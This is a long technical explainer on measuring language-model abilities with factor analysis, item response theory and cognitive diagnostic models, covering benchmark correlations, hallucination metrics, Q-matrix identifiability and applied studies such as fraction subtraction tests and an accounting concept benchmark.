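A correlation matrix shows, for every pair of tests, how closely the scores on one follow the scores on the other. A value of 1 means that they rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no such relationship. Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024), in *metabench*, calculated one for more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models. These are the correlations for four of their six benchmarks:

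| | MMLU | GSM8K | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K | 0.76 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| HellaSwag | 0.82 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.65 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 1 |

MMLU and GSM8K have the second-highest correlation in the table, although MMLU contains many factual questions and GSM8K's word problems take several steps of arithmetic. Their correlation should be among the lowest if recall and reasoning were the main difference among these tests. MMLU correlates least with TruthfulQA, although both consist mostly of questions about what is true.

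### One factor or several

Factor analysis tries to explain such a matrix with a few unobserved abilities, called factors. In the simplest version, each model has one factor score *f*, and its standardised score on test *i* is

*x*ᵢ = λᵢ*f* + *e*ᵢ.

The loading λᵢ measures how strongly the test depends on the factor, and *e*ᵢ is the part of the score specific to that test, including luck. If one factor is enough to explain how scores correlate, the correlation between any two tests should equal the product of their loadings. In metabench, MMLU has a loading of 0.872 and GSM8K has a loading of 0.812, so the predicted correlation is 0.71. The observed correlation is 0.76, so one factor accounts for most of the relationship.

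A single factor explained 79.3% of the variation in scores across all six benchmarks. Kipnis and colleagues also tried two factors, but the second factor changed with the method of scoring. With raw scores, it added only 4.3 percentage points and separated TruthfulQA from the other tests. With statistical estimates of ability on each benchmark, it added 8.1 points and grouped MMLU and GSM8K together, apart from the rest. Neither result resembles a division between knowledge and reasoning.

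Two earlier studies reviewed in Ryan Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* had reached different conclusions. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* and found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. GSM8K and another mathematics test depended mainly on the reasoning factor, while two tests of factual knowledge depended mainly on comprehension. This is about as close as such studies have come to separating recall from reasoning. But the comprehension factor also included tests of deductive reasoning, and the two factors correlated at 0.51. The factor model also fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, as might be expected with only 29 models.

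Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used 591 models and started from a theory of human abilities, descended from Cattell's, that separates fluid reasoning from domain-specific knowledge. They couldn't get an acceptable fit with that division. The data instead fit a general factor behind every test, which explained 65.6% of the variation, plus a smaller factor that combined reading and writing with domain knowledge. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis to 156 models and ten current benchmarks, and again found one factor, which explained 75% of the variation.

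### Item response theory with one ability and with several

Factor analysis of total scores can't show whether the recall questions within MMLU behave differently from its reasoning questions. For that, researchers need the answers to individual items, and item response theory is the usual tool. Fischer's model, described earlier, gives each item a difficulty. The two-parameter model adds a measure of how sharply the item separates strong from weak test takers:

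*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*ᵢ(θₚ − βᵢ))).

Here θₚ and βᵢ are again ability and difficulty, and *a*ᵢ is the item's discrimination. If an item has difficulty 0 and discrimination 2, two models with abilities of 1 and −1 will succeed on it 88% and 12% of the time. If its discrimination is 0.5, they will succeed 62% and 38% of the time, so the item provides much less information about which model is stronger.

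With several abilities, each item gets a separate discrimination for each one. For two abilities the usual formula is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a*ᵢ₁θₚ₁ + *a*ᵢ₂θₚ₂ − δᵢ))),

where δᵢ again makes the item harder as it rises. If θₚ₁ were recall and θₚ₂ reasoning, the atomic number of magnesium should have a large *a*ᵢ₁ and an *a*ᵢ₂ near zero, and the lift puzzle the reverse. Nobody has to label the items beforehand, because the computer estimates these numbers from the pattern of right and wrong answers. But nothing in the calculation names the abilities either. Researchers do that afterwards, by looking at which items depend on which ability.

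The formula also adds the two abilities, so strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. With both discriminations at 1 and δᵢ at 2, a model with abilities of 1 and 1 has a 50% chance of success, and so does a model with −2 for recall and 4 for reasoning. This is wrong for a question that depends on an obscure fact, because reasoning cannot supply a fact the model has never encountered. Statistical models with discrete skills, the subject of the next section, can require both abilities.

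### What BenchMIRT found

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), applied this method to the results of 100 open language models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. Six of the benchmarks were meant to test general reasoning and ten to test safety, such as whether a model refuses to help with a crime. The analysis didn't use these labels, but it recovered two main dimensions, which the researchers named general reasoning and safety. Repeating the analysis from scratch always produced the same two. Predictions based on these dimensions were correct for 79% of unseen answers, compared with 70% for a simpler method based on each model's average score on the benchmark.

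The table shows how scores on some of the benchmarks correlate with the two dimensions. The direction of a dimension is arbitrary, and here the safer models are at the negative end.

| Benchmark | Subject | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic subjects | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.81 | −0.12 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 0.70 | −0.41 |
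| BBQ | Social stereotypes | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Dangerous scientific knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 0.32 | −0.90 |

WMDP is the most useful of these for separating recall from reasoning. It tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone cause harm, and Ai2 scored it so that a model does well by not supplying that knowledge. The correlation of −0.89 therefore means that models high on "general reasoning" gave more of the dangerous answers. With the sign reversed, this test of specialised knowledge correlates more strongly with the reasoning dimension than competition mathematics does. HarmBench's copyright questions were also closer to general reasoning than to safety, even though they include requests for song lyrics, which a model can hardly supply without remembering them.

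"General ability" would be a better name for the dimension, since it evidently covers knowledge as well as reasoning. MMLU-Pro may also have influenced it heavily, because the full benchmark has about 12,000 questions, which made up more than a third of the data if Ai2 used all of them.

BenchMIRT was unlikely to find a separate dimension for recall because none of its benchmarks consisted of simple factual questions. Ai2 acknowledges that a different set of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. Ten of the 16 were safety benchmarks, so differences in how readily models refuse were bound to be prominent. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier, and each question's properties were estimated from only 100 answers. Kipnis and colleagues had far more models but still estimated only one ability per benchmark, because estimating several reliably requires many more test takers per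 item.

Researchers can also specify the two abilities in advance. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) included both knowledge and reasoning in a statistical model of how AI agents perform on scientific tasks. Together they accounted for 45% of the variation the model explained, more than anything else. Because that figure combines the two, it shows that the choice of language model matters, but not that a language model's knowledge and reasoning are distinct.

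### A test of factual recall

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer to a pure test of recall. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, medicine and software, each with a short exact answer such as a name or a date. Models get no search engine or documents and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

A grading model then sorts the responses into correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) and abstained (*a*). Three measures come out of this:

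- Accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

Accuracy mostly reflects how many facts a model can produce. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, so it reflects how often the model guesses when it should decline. The index combines the two, which makes it a poor measure of knowledge. GPT-5, at its high setting, tied for the best accuracy, at 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, ranked above GPT-5 on the index with an accuracy of only 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%.

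Even accuracy depends a little on how often a model guesses. Suppose two models have the same knowledge. On a set of 100 questions, both are sure of the same 40 correct answers, and their guesses on the other 60 would be right one time in five. If one model always answers, it gets 52 right and 48 wrong, for an accuracy of 52%, a hallucination rate of 100% and an index of 4. If the other declines whenever it is unsure, it has an accuracy of 40%, a hallucination rate of 0% and an index of 40.

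Jackson and colleagues conclude that overall intelligence doesn't reliably predict either strong knowledge or a low hallucination rate. Their evidence is better for the hallucination rate than for knowledge. They compare the Omniscience Index with a composite of ten other tests, and two of their main examples, MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b, did badly on the index because they guessed so much. But accuracy rose clearly with model size among models whose size is public, and the two most accurate models, GPT-5 and Grok 4, were also among the leading reasoning models of 2025.

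Artificial Analysis now uses a version with 3,000 questions and counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in its overall index, giving accuracy twice the weight. In its recent results, the models that lead on reasoning tests are not the best at declining to guess. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), the firm reported hallucination rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, which had just led HLE-Diamond. GPT-6.2 Astra, which the firm found strong in science, had a rate of 59%, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

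These rates don't indicate which model knows the most facts. The two halves of HLE-Diamond are more informative, since Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored level on reasoning but eight points apart on knowledge. That gap is compatible with a strong general factor, because a correlation over thousands of models mostly reflects the large differences between weak and strong ones. The best few can still rank differently on different tests.

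### Why the scores rise together

Larger models trained on more text usually both know more and reason better, so the two scores can rise together even if they come from different processes. In this invented example, five models of increasing size take a recall test and a reasoning test, and researchers then test the largest one again after two interventions:

| Model | Recall test | Reasoning test |
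|---|---|---|
| A, the smallest | 20% | 15% |
| B | 35% | 32% |
| C | 50% | 47% |
| D | 65% | 66% |
| E, the largest | 80% | 80% |
| E, with thinking switched off | 74% | 35% |
| E, with some of its weights removed | 45% | 78% |

Across the five original models, recall and reasoning scores have a correlation of 0.999, so factor analysis would find a single ability. Yet one intervention mostly damages reasoning and the other mostly damages recall, which could hardly happen if both scores came from one process. Including the two altered versions lowers the correlation to 0.60, so the correlation between abilities depends on which models exist. Developers have so far built few models that know a lot but reason badly, or that know little but reason well.

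Real interventions have had similar but less clear-cut effects. When Merullo and colleagues removed certain weights, performance fell much more on facts than on logical reasoning, though it fell most on arithmetic. In Ma and Hewitt's tests, thinking helped GPT-OSS-20B far more with competition mathematics than with trivia. In *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a test of Korean facts, thinking raised the best model's score only from 32.6 to 34.3.

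Kearns tested whether the general factor merely reflects model size. Across 19 varied tasks, including tracking shuffled objects and spotting sarcasm, the average correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score predictable from the number of weights. Size therefore explains some of the correlation but far from all of it, perhaps because models of the same size differ in the amount and quality of their training text.

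Kearns then compared an ordinary factor model with his own, which includes size and allows scores to level off near the top and bottom of the scale. The ordinary model gave a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared, while his gave two large factors, with 41% and 36%. He attributes this partly to including size, but a version without size that still let scores level off gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%. The dominant factor seems to have split because of how he treated the scores, which is another reason not to read too much into the number of factors.

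Another problem is that many models on public leaderboards are lightly altered copies of the same few originals. Kipnis and colleagues compare the extreme case to testing batches of clones. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn more generally that AI benchmark data often depart from the conditions of human testing. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* analysed more than 1,500 models, taking into account which original each came from. It found three capabilities linked in sequence: general problem-solving, following instructions and mathematical reasoning. Knowledge was not one of them, though the six benchmarks used may not have been suited to revealing it.

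### Factors that follow the subject or the format

Finding two factors wouldn't settle whether knowledge and reasoning are separate abilities either, because tests differ in more than the thinking they require. For example, Burnell and colleagues found a language-modelling factor, but the tasks that depended on it measured how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and they were scored in bits per byte instead of correct answers. The factor may represent a separate ability or just a different way of scoring.

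*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* tested ten models on visual pattern-completion puzzles, a classic test of fluid intelligence in people. Scores had almost no correlation with the models' average on standard benchmarks (0.09), but among the six models that also had scores on ARC-AGI 2, another test of abstract patterns, the correlation between the two tests was 0.87. The puzzles may measure a reasoning ability that standard benchmarks miss, or they may measure how well models perceive the images. With so few models, the result could also be partly chance.

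A test of recall and reasoning can easily confuse the type of question with its subject. If all the recall questions are about history and all the reasoning questions are about mathematics, two factors might appear only because some developers trained their models on more mathematics. A better design would use both types of question in both subjects, with the same answer format throughout. Stating a theorem would be a recall question in mathematics, and working out the order of four events from a set of clues would be a reasoning question in history. If the factors reflect how models answer, scores on stating theorems should group with scores on remembering dates. If they group with scores on solving equations instead, the factors reflect the subject.

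## How do cognitive diagnostic models work?

A cognitive diagnostic model (CDM) replaces continuous abilities with a list of named skills, each of which a test taker either has or lacks, and infers the list from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Unlike the item response formula for several abilities, a CDM can be set up so that strong reasoning doesn't make up for a missing fact. Researchers developed these models mainly for schools, so that teachers could learn which skills a pupil lacks as well as how many questions the pupil got right.

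### The Q-matrix and the item formula

The starting point is a table that the American psychometrician Kikumi Tatsuoka introduced in 1983. This *Q-matrix* has a row for each item and a column for each skill, with a 1 where the item requires the skill and a 0 where it doesn't. *Cognitive diagnostic modelling in healthcare professions education* compares it to the blueprint of a test. In this small example, F stands for knowing a fact and R for chaining steps of reasoning:

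| Item | F | R |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What is the atomic number of magnesium? | 1 | 0 |
| 2. On which upward trip does the lift reach floor 38? | 0 | 1 |
| 3. Which element has twice as many protons as magnesium? | 1 | 1 |

A *skill profile* is the set of skills a test taker has. Two skills, F and R, allow four profiles: neither, F only, R only and both. Each further skill doubles the number, so *K* skills allow 2 to the power *K*.

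The profile doesn't fully determine the answers. A *slip* is a wrong answer from someone who has the required skills, and a *guess* is a right answer from someone who doesn't. The most widely used CDM, DINA, gives each item its own slip rate *s* and guess rate *g*. The probability of a right answer is

*P* = (1 − *s*)^ξ × *g*^(1 − ξ),

where ξ is 1 if the test taker has every skill the item requires and 0 otherwise. So *P* is 1 − *s* for people who have all the required skills and *g* for everyone else. Someone who lacks one required skill does no better than someone who lacks them all. The name is short for "deterministic input, noisy 'and' gate", after the electronic component that switches on only when all its inputs are on.

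DINO replaces "and" with "or", so its ξ is 1 if the test taker has at least one of the listed skills. *Learning Item-Attribute Relationship in Q-Matrix Based Diagnostic Classification Models* (Liu, Xu and Ying, 2018) defines both models and shows that they are mirror images, so results about one usually carry over to the other.

G-DINA, a generalised version that Jimmy de la Torre published in 2011, lets skills contribute both separately and jointly. For an item that lists F and R, with each letter equal to 1 if the test taker has the skill and 0 if not,

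*P* = β₀ + β₁F + β₂R + β₃FR.

The first term is the chance of success with neither skill, the next two are what each skill adds alone, and the last is the extra effect of having both. Here are the three models for item 3, with invented values for G-DINA:

| Profile | DINA | DINO | G-DINA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| F only | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| R only | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

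DINA suits a question that requires both an obscure fact and a derivation, because neither can replace the other. DINO suits a question that can be solved in either of two ways, such as the lift puzzle when some solvers derive the method and others remember the snail puzzle. G-DINA covers both cases but needs more test takers, because an item that requires two skills has four unknown numbers to estimate instead of two, and an item that requires five has 32.

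### Diagnosing one solver

Suppose that every item has a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2, and that a solver gets item 1 right and the other two wrong. Under DINA, the likelihood of a profile is the probability that someone with that profile would give exactly these answers. It is the product of the probabilities for the three items:

| Profile | Item 1 right | Item 2 wrong | Item 3 wrong | Likelihood | Probability of profile |
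|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.128 | 18% |
| F only | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.576 | 79% |
| R only | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.016 | 2% |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 1% |

The last column assumes that the four profiles were equally probable before the test. The likelihoods add up to 0.729, so the probability of F only is 0.576/0.729, or 0.79. The main rival explanation is that the solver has neither skill and guessed item 1.

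Without the first two items, the test has only the one that requires both skills. A solver with neither skill, F only, or R only fails it with probability 0.8. After a wrong answer, each of these three profiles has a probability of 32%, and the profile with both skills has a probability of 4%. A hundred more items that require both skills would not help distinguish the three incomplete profiles, because all three have the same chance of success on every item. Testing a million solvers would show roughly how many have both skills, but not how many of the rest lack the fact, the reasoning, or both. Any test made up entirely of hard questions that need both skills has this problem, however carefully its makers wrote them.

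With only item 2 removed, item 3 can show whether a solver has R, but only if the solver also has F. Solvers without F fail item 3 at the same rate whether or not they can reason. Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying (2013) describe this problem in *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification*.

### Estimating the unknowns

In practice, researchers don't know the slip rates, the guess rates or how common each profile is, so they estimate them from the answers of many test takers. With two skills, the probability of one person's answers is

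*P*(answers) = *p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + *p*₃*L*₃ + *p*₄*L*₄,

where each *p* is the share of the population with a given profile and each *L* is a likelihood like those in the table. Researchers look for the values that make everyone's answers, taken together, most probable. Multiplying across items assumes that slips and guesses are independent once the profile is fixed, which may fail if two questions depend on the same obscure fact.

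The usual method, the expectation-maximisation algorithm, starts with rough values and repeats two steps until the values settle. It first calculates each solver's profile probabilities, as in the example above. It then treats these probabilities as fractions of solvers and re-estimates the rates. If the probabilities of having F add up to 600 among 1,000 solvers, and 60 of that total comes from solvers who got item 1 wrong, the new slip rate for item 1 is 60/600, or 10%.

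Bayesian methods instead draw many plausible sets of values, which also shows how uncertain each estimate is, but they are slower. *Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (Shang, Erosheva and Xu, 2022) reports that, in a test with ten skills and 1,000 simulated test takers, expectation-maximisation took about 5 minutes and a Bayesian version took 95. The usual methods become impractical as skills are added, because ten skills allow 1,024 profiles and twenty allow more than a million. Liu, Xu and Gu (2026) had to work around this problem for AI benchmarks in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*.

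### When the answers determine the skills

Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if different values of its unknowns always predict different patterns of answers. Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, proved exactly when this holds for DINA, provided that the Q-matrix is correct and some test takers have each profile. The test has to meet three conditions:

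- Each skill has at least one item that requires that skill and no other.
- At least three items require each skill.
- After setting aside one single-skill item for each skill, no two skills have the same column of zeros and ones in the rest of the Q-matrix.

The three-item test fails the second condition, because only two of its items require each skill. It could diagnose the solver only because the example supplied the slip and guess rates. Three items have eight possible patterns of answers, whose shares must add up to 1, so the data provide only seven independent numbers for estimating nine unknowns: three slip rates, three guess rates and three independent profile shares. Adding a second F item and a second R item gives a five-item test that meets all the conditions.

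The third condition is the least obvious. Gu and Xu simulated a ten-item test in which one item required only the first skill, one required only the second, and eight required both. Even with 100,000 test takers, quite different values fitted the answers equally well. In one solution, the guess rates on the two single-skill items were both 20%, and in another they were 32% and 5%. When they simulated a six-item test that met all the conditions, the average squared error in the profile shares fell by about four-fifths as the number of test takers rose from 400 to 2,000.

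The same conditions are enough for DINO. A test for G-DINA has to meet them too, but may need to meet others as well.

Many real tests fail the first condition, because writing an item that requires only one skill is often impractical. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving no verdict on a skill when the answers contain no information about it. They simulated 5,000 people taking a six-item test of three skills. Ordinary DINA misclassified between 19% and 44% of them on the third skill, depending on the algorithm's arbitrary starting values. Withholding unsupported verdicts reduced the errors to 4%, but left 56% of people without a verdict on that skill. When an item must combine skills, they advise pairing the skill of interest with basic ones that most people have. A test of reasoning should therefore rely on facts that nearly everyone knows, as the lift puzzle does.

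### Checking the Q-matrix

These models take the Q-matrix as given, but its entries are usually experts' judgements about what an item demands, much like Bloom labels. Pupils' answers can help check those judgements. Liu, Xu and Ying use the sums 2 + 3, 5 × 2 and (2 + 3) × 2, which require addition, multiplication and both, respectively. If nobody slips or guesses, the share of pupils who solve the third sum should equal the share who solve both of the others. If the Q-matrix wrongly listed only multiplication for the third sum, it would predict the same share as for 5 × 2. Their method looks for the Q-matrix whose predictions best fit the data, after allowing for slips and guesses. Trying every possible matrix works only for tiny tests, because the number of matrices grows from 64 for three items and two skills to 2 to the power 160 for 20 items and eight skills.

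More often, researchers start with the experts' version and look for entries to change. Suppose the experts listed only F for an item, but the estimated success rate is 30% for people with only F and 88% for people with both F and R. This suggests the item also requires R. *Applying GenAI to Optimize Q-Matrix Construction for Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment* recommends G-DINA for such checks because it assumes the least about how skills combine, so a wrong assumption is less likely to make a poor Q-matrix look good.

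With a suitable test, the answers can determine the whole Q-matrix. *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018) proves this for DINA and shows that 12 items can be enough for eight skills, where earlier theorems required 17. But the calculation recovers only columns of zeros and ones, so a person still has to look at the items and decide whether a column represents reasoning, as with the factors in factor analysis.

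### Subtracting fractions

The best-known data for these models come from Tatsuoka's test of fraction subtraction, which 536 American middle school pupils took. It has 20 problems and, in the usual Q-matrix, eight skills, such as finding a common denominator and borrowing from the whole number. Shang and colleagues give estimates from DINA for every problem, including these:

| Problem | Skills listed | Guess rate | Slip rate |
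|---|---|---|---|
| 6/7 − 4/7 | Subtract numerators | 9% | 4% |
| 2/3 − 2/3 | Subtract numerators | 44% | 18% |
| 3/4 − 3/8 | Find a common denominator, subtract numerators | 2% | 4% |
| 3 3/8 − 2 5/6 | Separate the whole number, find a common denominator, borrow, subtract numerators | 1% | 34% |

The first two problems have the same row in the Q-matrix but very different guess rates. Presumably many pupils who couldn't subtract fractions saw that anything minus itself is 0. Luck can't explain the difference, since pupils are no more likely to hit on 0 by chance than on 2/7. The "guess" rate therefore includes correct answers reached by any method that the Q-matrix leaves out. On a test of recall and reasoning, it would include correct answers that came from remembering the item.

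The test's Q-matrix fails the first condition because only two of the eight skills, subtracting numerators and separating a whole number from a fraction, have an item that requires no other skill. Zhang and colleagues found that the answers can distinguish only 58 groups among the 256 possible profiles, and two of those groups contain 64 profiles each. They estimate that the test provides information about "simplify before subtracting" for only 48% of pupils.

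The diagnosis for the rest depends on assumptions. One version of DINA assumes that having one skill makes no other skill more likely. It gave a pupil who got every problem wrong a 94% probability of being able to reduce answers to their simplest form. By its estimates, such pupils could do nearly everything except subtract numerators. Zhang and colleagues remark that common sense suggests something is wrong.

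Later researchers often used fewer skills. *Scalable Bayesian Approach for the DINA Q-matrix Estimation Combining Stochastic Optimization* (2021) uses four, and reports that eight had proved too detailed in earlier attempts to estimate the Q-matrix from these data. *Estimating CDMs Using the Slice-Within-Gibbs Sampler* uses five skills to analyse 15 of the problems.

### Vectors, graphs and Newton's laws

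In *Applying cognitive diagnostic models to mechanics concept inventories*, Le, Nissen and colleagues (2025) used DINA to analyze three multiple-choice tests that American universities use to measure learning in introductory physics. Their data came from 19,889 students at the end of their courses. From teachers' learning objectives and the test items, they derived four skills: applying vectors, identifying relationships between physical quantities, rearranging equations, and reading or drawing graphs.

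They first included a fifth skill, knowing definitions, but dropped it because they considered it a memorised response and thought the other skills covered the material in greater depth. They also knew of no introductory physics tests that ask for definitions. The study therefore separates several kinds of understanding from one another but does not separate recall from reasoning.

Three researchers with physics teaching experience wrote the Q-matrices. At least two of them coded each item independently before they agreed on a final version. The statistical check then suggested changing 26 of the 306 entries. The researchers accepted a change only if most of them thought it fitted the definition of the skill, and they accepted 13. For example, they agreed that item 7 of the Force Concept Inventory requires students to identify a relationship between quantities. Accepting all 26 changes would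 have fitted the model more closely to these students' answers, but might have made the skills' names less accurate.

The table shows how reliably the model classified students on each skill, where 1 is perfect. Misfit measures how much the correlations between items differ from the model's predictions. A misfit below 0.05 is good, and one below 0.08 is acceptable.

| Test | Items | Vectors | Relationships | Graphs | Equations | Misfit |
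|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force Concept Inventory | 30 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.79 | – | 0.062 |
| Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation | 47 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.91 | – | 0.110 |
| Energy and Momentum Conceptual Survey | 25 | 0.94 | 0.95 | – | 0.63 | 0.041 |

The two lowest accuracies are for skills with only one or two items. Five items were enough for an accuracy of 0.94 on vectors in the energy and momentum survey, which is encouraging for short tests. However, the researchers calculated these accuracies from the model's own probabilities, not by comparison with students' true skills, which nobody knows. The accuracies are therefore trustworthy only if the model is right.

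The force and motion test gives good reason for caution. All 47 of its items require the relationships skill, so no item tests vectors or graphs alone. Under DINA, if students lack the relationships skill, their answers contain no information about their other skills, yet the reported accuracies are above 0.9. The model also fitted this test badly. Le and colleagues tried G-DINA, and also analyzed each half of the test and different groups of students separately, but none of this explained the poor fit.

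### Fitting skills to an existing test

Le and colleagues chose the skills after the mechanics tests had been written. Researchers call this approach *retrofitting*, and it is more common than building a test around a list of skills. Coates (2026), in *Are attributes in "true" diagnostic classification modelling studies theoretically distinct*, reviews the objections to it. Test makers often design a test to measure one overall ability, so it may not support separate scores for different skills. Because the items are fixed, some skills have too few, and researchers merge or drop those skills to make the statistics work. The resulting model often fits the data badly and may not help a teacher understand what a pupil is thinking. Few of these studies check well enough whether pupils use the listed skills. Some critics therefore don't want retrofitted studies to count as diagnostic modelling.

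Defenders accept most of this but argue that imperfect feedback can still be useful. Coates adds that purpose-built and retrofitted tests aren't fundamentally different. Even a narrow skill such as converting a whole number to a fraction has parts, since the pupil has to choose a denominator and then multiply. A broad skill such as algebra could also work as a single skill, if pupils reliably recognise an algebra problem and choose a suitable method. Coates still expects practical problems with broad skills, and thinks they suit only a narrow range of tests.

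One of his examples is TIMSS, the international mathematics survey, which researchers have retrofitted with seven skills: four topics and three kinds of thinking (knowing, applying and reasoning). If the Q-matrix gives each question one topic and one kind of thinking, no question requires reasoning alone. DINA then can't fully separate the skills, however many pupils take the test.

The most direct answer to the objections is to choose the skills first. In *Beyond retrofitting*, Sun and Yin (2026) studied an English reading test for Chinese university students whose makers had assigned each item to a skill in advance. They checked these assignments against students' spoken thoughts, experts' judgements and the answers of 642 test takers. The evidence generally supported the assignments but showed that one section required searching a text for information, a skill missing from the original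 plan. A test designed for diagnosis therefore still has to be checked against the skills people use when they take it.

### Skills that people half have

A yes-or-no skill seems too crude for something like knowing facts, because everyone knows some facts and not others. G-DINA gives some credit to people who have one of two required skills, but it doesn't solve this problem because it still treats each skill as all or nothing.

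Shang and colleagues instead give each person a score between 0 and 1 for each skill, which acts as the probability that the skill is available on any one item. Suppose a solver's scores are 0.8 for F and 0.5 for R. On an item that needs both, both are available with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. With a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2, the chance of a right answer is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48, whereas ordinary DINA allows only 0.2 or 0.9.

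This version fitted the fraction data much better. Several skills, such as finding a common denominator, still came out close to all or nothing, while others, such as separating a whole number from a fraction, were more gradual. In an English grammar test with 2,922 test takers and three skills, most people had intermediate scores on all three. The yes-or-no assumption therefore seems reasonable for some steps in a fixed procedure, but much less so for broad abilities, which recall and reasoning surely resemble more closely.

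### Whether skill scores add to the total

Separate skill scores may also add little information beyond the total score. *The accuracy and consistency of mastery for each content domain*, a study of medical licensing examinations, notes that educators like separate scores for each subject area but psychometricians are wary of them. Researchers often find flat profiles, in which people have either all the skills or none.

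The fraction data give this objection some support. In *Equivalence Set Restricted Latent Class Models (ESRLCM)* (2024), the best model had only nine groups of pupils. The researchers could rank five of them, containing 90% of the pupils, from least to most skilled, so a pupil's total score would reveal a good deal about the pupil's group. *Model Selection for Cogitative Diagnostic Analysis of the Reading Comprehension Test* compared G-DINA and another CDM with a model that uses several continuous abilities. The continuous model fitted a reading test better and classified simulated test takers more accurately, and its advantage grew as the skills became more closely correlated.

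In reply, Sun and Yin point out that people with the same total can have different skills. A solver who passes only the magnesium question and one who passes only the lift puzzle both score one out of three, but they need different help. How confidently we can tell them apart with a CDM depends on how often solvers have one skill without the other. Suppose 48% of solvers have both skills, 48% have neither, 2% have only F and 2% have only R. The probability that the solver who passed only item 1 has only F then falls from 79% to 15%, and a lucky guess becomes the best explanation. To get back to 79%, the test would need three items of each kind, and the solver would have to pass all three that require only the fact and fail the other six.

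## Can cognitive diagnostic models split AI scores into skills?

Researchers have fitted cognitive diagnostic models, or closely related models, to the answers of from 30 to nearly 4,000 language models. The resulting skill profiles suggest that language models with similar total scores can be good at different subjects. But the skills are mostly topics and task types, and none of these studies tests recall against reasoning.

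### Seventy accounting concepts

*From Scores to Skills* (Kuang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a new test written around a list of skills, as critics of retrofitting recommend. The test covers 70 concepts, such as leases and long-term investment decisions, taken from the outline of China's certified public accountant exam. An undergraduate, a master's student and an associate professor of finance wrote three questions for each concept and checked one another's work. Their agreement on which concept each question tests was 0.94, where 1 is perfect.

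Thirty models answered each of the 210 questions ten times. Kuang and colleagues then used matrix factorisation, which looks for a few hidden skills and gives each one three sets of numbers: how much each question depends on it, how strong each model is in it, and how closely each concept relates to it. Multiplying the question numbers by the model numbers should roughly reproduce the right and wrong answers, and multiplying the question numbers by the concept numbers should reproduce the Q-matrix. To calculate a model's mastery of a concept, they multiply the model's strength in each hidden skill by the concept's number for that skill and add the results. They count the concept as mastered when the total exceeds 0.9.

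| Model | Questions right | Concepts mastered, out of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 Pro (256k) | 84% | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 33 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77% | 39 |
| GLM-4 | 63% | 40 |
| Grok 3 | 63% | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 11 |

The profiles show differences between models that can't be seen in their total scores. Doubao and Gemini have the same total score, but Gemini did better on leases and contingencies, while Doubao did better on investment, financing and working capital.

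The counts of mastered concepts are harder to believe. GLM-4 has the most, 40, although it answered only about 132 questions correctly. If it got 90% of the questions on those concepts right, it got about 27% right on the other 30 concepts, roughly what guessing among four options would give. Doubao answered about 176 questions correctly, so even with a perfect record on its 34 mastered concepts, it must have got at least 69% right on the rest. "Not mastered" would then describe very different levels of accuracy in the two models.

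Part of the problem is that the 0.9 threshold is arbitrary. Halving all the question numbers and doubling the other two sets fits both tables exactly as well as before, but quadruples every mastery figure. The calculation settles on one solution by penalising large numbers, but that doesn't justify a threshold of 0.9.

Three questions per concept are also very few. A model with an 84% chance of answering each question correctly would get all three right for about 41 concepts and miss at least one for the other 29. It would seem to have strengths and weaknesses even though its knowledge was even across concepts.

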